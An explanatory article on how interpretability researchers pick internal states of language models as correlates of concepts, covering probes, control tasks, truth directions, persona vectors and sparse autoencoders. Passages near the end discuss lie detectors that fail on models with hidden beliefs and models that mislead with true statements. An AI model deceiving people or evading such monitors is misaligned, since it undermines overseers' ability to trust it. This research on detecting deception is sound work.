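# How interpretability researchers choose which internal state of a model stands for a concept

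## What is being chosen, and what counts as evidence

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers in the field often report that a network represents some concept, such as grammatical number, the truth of a statement or the sameness of two objects, and identify a part of the network's internals as that concept's counterpart. A neutral word for this part is *correlate*, which leaves open whether it plays any causal role. The parts of a network aren't labeled, so researchers have to pick the correlate from a very large number of candidates, and two researchers using different procedures can pick different parts for the same concept in the same network.

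### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are mostly words and pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The model then revises these vectors in a series of layers and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers for each token position. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position on a given input.

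Most current language models are transformers, which update their vectors by addition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write one layer as two steps: h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer. The attention component, Attn, moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on each position separately. Both components only add to the vectors they receive, so the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary to compute each token's probability.

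Take the sentence "The man with the children waves". The verb has to agree with "man", although the plural "children" is right next to the verb. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of agreement, calls an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. After the first five words, a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, split this task into three parts: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and favour the matching verb form. A model with no trace of the subject's number could not reliably favour the right form. Models that do well on such sentences therefore have "singular", or something with the same function, in their activations at some point between "man" and "waves", and researchers have to find where.

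### The candidates

Researchers choose among units of several kinds:

- A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation vector, usually inside an MLP.
- A *direction* is a line through the space of activations, along which every activation vector has a position.
- A *subspace* is a flat region of that space with several dimensions.
- An *SAE feature* is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns, without concept labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries.
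- An *attention head* is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention component, each with its own pattern of moving information between positions.
- A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

Early work treated neurons as the natural choice, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a neuron in an image classifier that fired for both lipstick and wild boars. They also explain the algebra behind this. Suppose a network with three coordinates reserves one for each of three concepts, so that "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and the other two axes belong to "noun" and "animal". A second network could spread every concept over all three coordinates, with (1.5, 7, 4) for "singular", and behave exactly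 like the first as long as only linear operations follow. In the second network, "singular" still has a direction, but no single coordinate stands for it. MLPs are a partial exception because they apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives the individual axes some significance, whereas the residual stream has no such function.

Researchers have proposed units of every kind on the list for grammatical number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found a subspace of 8 out of 768 dimensions in BERT, an older transformer that fills in a masked word. Solinsky and Pakhomov found SAE features in three models. Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b, then narrowed the head's role to a single direction. These findings need not conflict, since the models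 differ and a direction can be part of a head that belongs to a circuit.

Hao and Linzen's experiments on BERT show that the position of a concept's correlate can change from layer to layer. When they reflected the activations at every position in layer 8 to the opposite side of the number subspace, the model went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time. Doing this only at the subject's position left 57.5% of verbs correct. In sentences where only the subject revealed its number, intervening at the subject's position determined the verb form in the lower layers, but in the top layers they had to intervene at the verb's position.

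A model may also have no separate internal state for "singular". Yao and colleagues describe the ten neurons of their circuit that act at the subject as plural detectors. These neurons are highly active on plural subjects, and about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov got singular verbs by removing "plural" features from plural subjects, while the "singular" features they found were less effective for changing the verb. They conclude that the smallest of their models marks plural and treats singular as the default, and the two larger ones gave similar results. If that is right, the correlate of "singular" at "man" is mostly the absence of plural marking, and searching for whatever responds most strongly to singular nouns will give a poor answer.

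### What "represents" can mean

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its *content*, what that state is about. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies the distinction to language models and treats the pattern of activations across a task's inputs as the natural vehicle. For example, when "man" is the subject of a sentence, the activations at that word are a vehicle and *the subject is singular* is a content. A researcher can find the right vehicle and still get the content wrong. A direction that separates "man" from "men" might represent the grammatical number of the word, the number of people in the scene, or the number of the sentence's subject. Sentences where "children" appears but is not the subject help to tell these apart,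 as does "scissors", which takes a plural verb even for a single object.

The verb "represent" is also ambiguous. Harding notes that people in machine learning often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Philosophers use the word to explain why a system succeeds at a task, as in saying that it would have failed if it had not represented the subject as singular. "The model represents the subject as singular" can therefore mean at least three different things.

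The weakest claim is that an observer can read the subject's number from the state, typically by training a *probe*, a small separate classifier. A stronger claim is that the state affects behaviour, so that changing it changes the verb. The strongest is that the state is the model's own variable for number. It would then take its singular value whenever the subject is singular, regardless of the rest of the sentence, and setting it to plural would have exactly the effects of a plural subject.

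Evidence for a weaker claim, such as that a probe can read a concept from a model's internal state, does not establish a stronger one, such as that the model uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding *functional* if the model relies on it and *spurious* if a probe can read it but the model does not use it. Readability is necessary for use, because later layers cannot recover information about the input that is missing from everything they receive. But it is not sufficient. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their smallest model puts more features on plural nouns than influence the verb.

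A direction can also affect a model's choice between singular and plural verbs without encoding the subject's number. For example, adding a direction that raises the probability of every word ending in "-s" would favour "waves" over "wave" whatever the subject. Hao and Linzen checked for side effects of this general sort by applying their intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's predictions for those words did not suffer, whereas interventions along random subspaces of the same size raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) by a factor of 52.8 on average. This is decent evidence that the subspace is specific to number. It is harder to say whether it is *the* number variable, because Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on separate subspaces for the number of nouns and the number of verbs, which would mean that a linguist's single category corresponds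 to at least two things in the model.

Harding's own criteria overlap with these claims. Under them, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Interpretability papers seldom discuss the third criterion. Suppose a model continues the example with "wave". We might want to explain the error by saying that the state had its plural value although the subject was singular. This explanation needs an account on which the state was wrong about the subject, rather than being about something else, such as the nearest noun. Philosophical theories of content attempt to provide such an account.

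### Three levels of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Here is the hierarchy applied to the example, where h stands for the activations at "man" in some layer.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves unsupported |
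|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h differ systematically between sentences with singular and plural subjects? | An observer can decode number from this layer | That the model represents or computes number there |
| Intervention | If researchers set h to a plural value, does "wave" become more probable across a set of sentences? | Changing h changes the verb under the tested conditions | That h is the mechanism for number, or that the effect extends to new kinds of sentence |
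| Counterfactual | The model read "The man with the children" and wrongly favoured "wave". Would a particular change to h have produced "waves" on that run? | On that run, the change would have corrected the verb | That the same change works on other inputs, unless researchers also have a structural model |

The associational question compares p(singular | h) with p(singular). The interventional question compares p("waves" | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary p("waves"), where "do" means that the experimenter fixes h at the value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. The answers can differ because of a common cause. If every plural subject in a sample ended in "-s", some state might track the letter, and a probe could read number from that state almost perfectly. The probe would fail on a subject like "men", and the model's choice of verb might never have depended on that state.

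Joshi and colleagues conclude from the hierarchy that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. They complain that papers often use the language of control or mechanism to report associations. They also caution that even an experiment at the right level may not single out one answer (a problem of *identifiability*), because a whole class of candidates may fit the evidence equally well.

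### The linear representation hypothesis

Most selection procedures narrow the search by assuming that the correlate is a direction or a linear subspace, which is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The intuition is older and comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The survey found that five papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 had by December 2025.

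The hypothesis is appealing because it lets researchers use one direction both to measure a concept and to change it. If grammatical number lies along a direction φ, then the projection of an activation vector onto φ measures how plural the state is, and adding a multiple of φ should push the model towards plural verbs. Sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea when they rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. Lee and colleagues list nearly forty papers that adopt the hypothesis to justify a method, compared with eleven that report supporting examples and six that report counterexamples.

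Researchers define the linear representation hypothesis differently. A strong version holds that every feature lies along a direction, and a weak version that only some do. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that a counterexample was not one of those features. An influential formal version, by Park and colleagues, uses pairs of contexts that vary only in the concept. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates it, the difference between the activations for the two contexts must be a positive multiple of one fixed vector. The step from "The man with the children" to "The men with the children" should then point the same way as the step from "The dog…" to "The dogs…". A probe requires much less than this. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that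 in image models, a flat boundary can separate the classes without there being any consistent direction along which to manipulate the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Evidence that models represent concepts linearly is mixed. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Whether the board representation appeared linear therefore depended on which concepts the researchers probed for. Lee and colleagues accordingly want researchers to specify the model, location, feature and set of inputs for every claim of linearity.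 They also want researchers to specify whether the claim concerns formation (some linear map from the activations predicts the label with an average error below a stated tolerance) or use (intervening on the representation produces the corresponding change in output). Hao and Linzen's result meets that standard for subject number in BERT's layer 8, on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb.

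### Features, and how many there are

Definitions of "feature" have changed in the same way. Joshi and colleagues still define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat whether it means anything as a separate question. Barez and colleagues include the evidence in the definition: a feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of that concept. This excludes a direction that a probe can read but the model does not use, as well as one that changes the verb without tracking the number of the subject.

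They warn that a structure that passes may be only one of many that the model has for the same concept. This is the case in Pythia-1b. Replacing the activations of Yao and colleagues' circuit with their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, and swapping in the activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved that preference 83% of the way to the other verb form. But a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition ("with", in the example) also carry the number signal, and the researchers say that their circuit is not the complete mechanism. Early in training, when the model already got its verbs right, two other heads transported almost all of the signal.

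## Choosing by what can be read out: probes and average differences

The easiest way to look for a correlate of grammatical number is to compare a network's activations on singular and plural subjects without changing the network. Researchers need only a set of labelled sentences and the network's activations on each. They can then train a classifier and use the direction along which it separates the two classes, or they can use the direction from the average singular activation to the average plural one. These directions usually differ, and one that is good for recognising plural subjects can be a poor description of how the network represents them.

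### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to probe Pythia-1b for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. She collects sentences, labels each "singular" or "plural", runs the model on them and saves the activations. She then picks a layer and a token position, such as layer 8 at the subject noun, which gives her one vector h of 2,048 numbers per sentence. She fits a linear probe to most of these vectors and holds back the rest for testing. The probe is p(plural | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probe gives high probability to the right labels. She repeats this for each layer and position and compares the probes' scores on the held-back sentences. The vector w from the highest-scoring probe is her candidate for the direction that stands for grammatical number.

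The held-out test is essential because a linear probe on 2,048 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 2,049 vectors, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training sentences therefore shows very little. Even a held-out test can be too easy. If "man" appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can get the label right from the word alone. It's safer to hold out whole nouns, so that no subject in the test appears in the training sentences.

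The choice of position also affects the score. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two transformers, BART and T5, for the state of a simulated world, such as whether a chest is empty after the player has taken the key out of it. In a text-based game, probes on BART's activations at the last mention of an object got every fact about it right for 96.5% of objects, compared with 93.6% at the first mention. Most of the raw score, however, didn't depend on anything BART had learned. Their main probe scored 95.2%, but a version with no language model scored 81.8%, and one on a network with random weights scored 74.5%.

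Many such settings can vary, and Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise against trusting any single score. They recommend training probes over a range of complexities and checking whether one layer outperforms another across that range. They also recommend comparing vectors of equal length, since a shorter vector may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and look better than it is.

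### What a probe's loss shows

Information theory gives a precise reading of a probe's success. The mutual information I(Z;h) is the number of bits of uncertainty about a label Z that disappear once we know the activation h. It equals H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of the labels. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that a probe provides a bound. The probe's expected loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label, equals H(Z | h) plus a penalty for every way in which the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. This penalty is never negative, so

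I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − probe loss.

If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. A loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.87, then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.05 bits, this lower bound rises to 0.95 bits, even though the activations haven't changed. A probe that does no better than guessing has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of zero. The activations could still carry any amount of the information, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that it is absent.

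Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. This is right for estimating mutual information, but they also show why mutual information is of little use for choosing a correlate. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. BERT's activations then contain full information about every property that the sentence determines, and so would the activations of almost any other network that reads the sentence.

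They therefore measured how much information BERT adds to a simple lookup of the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT contained more information than the lookup in only five of eleven languages, and for grammatical relations between words it contained at most 12% more. Researchers usually want to know whether the information is easy to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure, so they need to restrict the probe in some way.

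### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the activations or has learned the task itself. To test this, they used a *control task*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For grammatical number, "man" might always count as plural and "dogs" as singular. The activations should not encode these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

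They tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, using 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of constraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

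Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which one looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there.

With control tasks, the researcher still has to tune the probe by hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the labels for a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the labels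 for the next block, Bob uses it to decode them, and so on through the data. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits to send.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. A different version of the code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. In the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the real tags was still shorter, at 163 kilobits against 267.

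Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show in *Pareto Probing* that always preferring simpler probes leads to absurd results. If only very simple probes count, a vector that encodes only the word's identity nearly always beats BERT at part-of-speech labelling, because that identity is almost all such a probe can use. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity, keeping the probes that no other probe beats on both, and comparing the resulting curves. Complexity can be measured by the rank of the probe's weight matrix or by how well the probe fits shuffled labels. They also argue that part-of-speech labelling is too easy to show what BERT adds. When the task was to recover a sentence's full grammatical tree, they found a wide gap between BERT and vectors that ignore context.

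Predicting grammatical number from the model's state at the subject noun is easy in the same sense. The word "man" is singular in nearly every sentence, so a probe at that position may be identifying the word and looking up its number in a table that the probe itself has learned. Probing at the position where the model predicts the verb is more informative, because the subject's number can only be there if the model has moved it there.

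### How researchers validate probes now

Control tasks are still a standard tool, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. For example, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models for 12 properties at 19 points during training. At each layer they trained real and control probes with three random seeds each, and reported selectivity instead of raw scores.

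They also checked whether the directions they found matter to the model's training objective. They measured what share of the gradient of the next-token loss falls within the probe's subspace, compared it with the share for a random subspace of the same size, and subtracted the same figure for the control probe. In Pythia-1b, the result was positive in 90% of measurements from training step 64 onwards. Small changes along these directions therefore affect the model's predictions more than expected from the control probes. For subject–verb agreement, this sensitivity peaked before the model improved most sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

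Giving words random labels is the wrong control when a probe can use a shortcut that doesn't depend on the words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation taken from a written chain of reasoning will lead to recovery when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by identifying an activation's position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The second control is more demanding here, because knowing the position doesn't help a probe beat it. All 50 probes beat it. Their average lead in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, is 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and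 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

None of these controls detects a *confound*, a different property that the model encodes and that correlates with the label. A probe for plural nouns that detects only their final "-s" could pass them all. To expose a confound, researchers need data in which one property occurs without the other. Lie-detection researchers now routinely test for confounds this way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a probe on one kind of lie and also scores it on kinds that were not in its training data.

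Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the activations carry the information, which is the first of Harding's three conditions. *Case Study*, an online assessment of probing as a method, therefore grades a claim supported only by a standard probe as merely "proposed". To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it.

### The average difference and the classifier's direction

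Let δ be the average plural activation minus the average singular one, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds this direction given unlimited data and equal covariances. The directions Σ⁻¹δ and δ are the same only in special cases, such as when all coordinates vary equally and independently.

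Here is a case with two coordinates. The difference between the means is δ = (2, 1), and the covariance matrix is Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. Then

Σ⁻¹ = (4/3) × [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], and Σ⁻¹δ = (4/3) × (2 − 0.5, −1 + 1) = (2, 0).

The classifier's direction is about 27 degrees away from the difference between the means. It ignores the second coordinate, even though plural subjects are on average 1 higher on it. The classifier can do this because the two coordinates vary together. A subject that is 2 higher on the first tends to be 1 higher on the second anyway, so the second adds no information once the first is known.

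With equally many singular and plural subjects, the classifier's direction gets 84.1% of them right and the mean difference gets 82.8%, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the two. The difference between the directions becomes important when a researcher wants to change the activation. Adding (2, 1) to the average singular activation produces the average plural one. Adding (2, 0) changes the first coordinate but leaves the second at its singular value, so any later layer that reads the second coordinate will still process the subject as singular.

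Brain imaging researchers met this problem earlier. In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguish *filters*, which extract a signal from the measurements, from *patterns*, which describe how the signal shows up in them. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus noise, and another records only the same noise. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives a large weight to a sensor that records no brain signal. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the brain would put the signal in the wrong place. To recover the pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data. In the earlier example, Σ × (2, 0) gives (2, 1), the difference between the means.

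So the classifier's direction suits detection, which only requires labeling new inputs of the same kind correctly, and the mean difference suits description. But the mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of inputs. If the plural sentences in the sample are also longer, length becomes part of the "number direction". Researchers can guard against this by using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number.

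### Truth directions

Truth is harder to isolate than number because many other properties of a statement correlate with it. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no truth labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They used LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The clearest failure was that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

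To find out what had gone wrong, Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple statements, each with a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", its negation, and "x is larger than y". They decided where to look by giving LLaMA-2 models a prompt that ended in a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced one activation at a time with the value it took when the prompt had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model shifted from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and its punctuation. Based on these interventions, they chose layer 15 at the full stop for the 13-billion-parameter model before training any probes.

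Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations help explain why probes have trouble with negation. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and later still they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may encode something like "close association" as well as truth. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that had learned association instead of truth would get the negated statements backwards.

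Training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. The researchers also tested whether their probes were detecting how probable a text is. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the models linearly encode something about truth beyond plausibility.

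They then compared directions using prompts about Spanish words, adding each direction to the activations of false statements or subtracting it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means that the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means that it judged false statements to be true as confidently as it did actual true statements, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
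|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

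In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference does far better than logistic regression, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. The two-coordinate example would lead us to expect this. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference has a smaller advantage, and logistic regression is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

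The last row should make us cautious about calling any of these *the* truth direction. That direction came from non-factual text and is bad at classifying truth, but it still moved the smaller model most of the way from false to true. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may be why the direction worked. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" either.

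Later detectors do better on the original tests. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex real-world lies. But a lie detector should find statements that the model itself believes to be false, and the newest evidence on this is discouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models. He then tested detectors on 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs, which he verified in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't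 support confident claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect truth direction would miss some deception, because a model can mislead people with statements that aren't false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models do this reliably.

### Persona vectors

Character traits don't come with a set of sentences to label as true or false, so researchers have to produce the contrast themselves. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model takes a short description of the trait and writes five pairs of opposed instructions (such as to be malicious or to be helpful) and 40 questions, half for finding the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers the questions under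 both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers keep only the answers that match their instruction, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

This gives one vector per layer. To choose a layer, Chen and colleagues add each vector to the model's activations while it is writing and pick the layer where this raises the trait score most. As with truth, researchers compute the direction from averages but choose its location by intervening on the model. This makes sense for controlling the trait, but the same layer may not be the best place to *detect* it.

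Detection still worked fairly well. The projection of the last prompt token's activation onto the vector, measured before the model had written anything, correlated with the answer's trait score at 0.75 to 0.83. Much of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. The vectors may also capture being told to act maliciously rather than the trait itself, much as a lie probe may capture being told to lie.

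Chen and colleagues partly answer this, because they also fine-tuned the models on data that brought out the traits without any such instruction. The resulting shift along a trait's vector correlated with the trait's expression at 0.76 to 0.97, but the shift along the vectors of *other* traits also correlated with that expression, at 0.34 to 0.86. The three vectors seem to share much of what the fine-tuning changed, and a difference of averages cannot separate the shared part from the part specific to one trait.

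## Choosing among features learned without labels

Probes and average differences start from a concept that a researcher has already labelled. To use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers first train it on unlabelled activations to get a dictionary of thousands of directions, and only then look for the one that matches "plural" or "true". This can turn up concepts that nobody had thought to label. But many of these directions may respond to plural nouns in some way, so the researcher still has to choose among them.

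### What the training objective rewards

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list of numbers z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where the function f sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and z_j measures how active entry j is on this input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

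L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the numbers in z, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ leads to fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Some versions replace the second term with a direct limit on the number of active entries. The dictionary has many more entries than the vector has coordinates. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for 2,304 coordinates.

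Researchers hope that this objective will recover the model's own features because of the *superposition hypothesis*, that a network has many more features than coordinates and each activation is a sum of only a few features. If so, a few entries should reconstruct an activation well only when they match the features that produced it. But L has no term for concepts, later layers or the model's output. Learning a direction that no later layer uses lowers the loss as much as learning one that determines the verb, if the two are equally large and common. Learning common features also lowers it more than learning rare ones.

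Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the right directions. They built artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known random directions, about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 entries each. When all directions were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one came close (a cosine similarity above 0.8) to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries, recovered 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as in real text. All four kinds now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial directions occurred independently of each other, so this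 test is easier than a real network in at least one respect.

### Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs

Even a well-trained SAE may not have exactly one entry for each human concept. It might have separate entries for plural animals, plural people and nouns that follow a number. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Someone who picks the best of these entries as the plural feature has found only part of what represents plurals in the model.

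The sparsity penalty can also make an entry that otherwise matches the concept well stay inactive on some examples of it. Suppose the activation at "children" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for plural and one for the word itself. Two separate entries, each active at 1, rebuild it perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry of length 1 that points halfway between them also rebuilds it perfectly, but its activity is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an entry for "children" that includes the plural direction, and the general plural entry then stays inactive on that word. This is *feature absorption*, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known ways SAEs learn corrupted features. A researcher looking only at the general entry would conclude that the model doesn't mark "children" as plural, although the plural direction is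 present in the activation.

The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies of this sensitivity, including Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They add that, under weak assumptions, dictionary learning theory gives no reason to expect a unique solution. A feature described as "the model's plural feature" may therefore be specific to one training run of one SAE. Joshi and colleagues accordingly accept an SAE as evidence for *a* sparse description of the activations, but not for a unique set of concepts.

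A sparse shift autoencoder is a variant with a stronger guarantee. It learns from the differences between the activations for paired inputs, such as "The man waves" and "The men wave". If the pairs vary the concepts in enough different combinations, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If every pair that changed the grammatical number also changed the topic, it would recover only a mixture of the two. The guarantee therefore depends on the researcher's choice of pairs, much as a probe depends on the choice of labelled examples.

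### Reading and labelling an entry

The simplest way to find out what an entry stands for is to read the passages on which it is most active. If they all contain plural nouns at the relevant position, the researcher calls the entry a plural feature. Nobody can do this by hand for 73,728 entries, so researchers usually use a language model. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which an entry was most active and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model only that description and 100 other passages, exactly half of which activated the entry, and asked it to predict which ones did.

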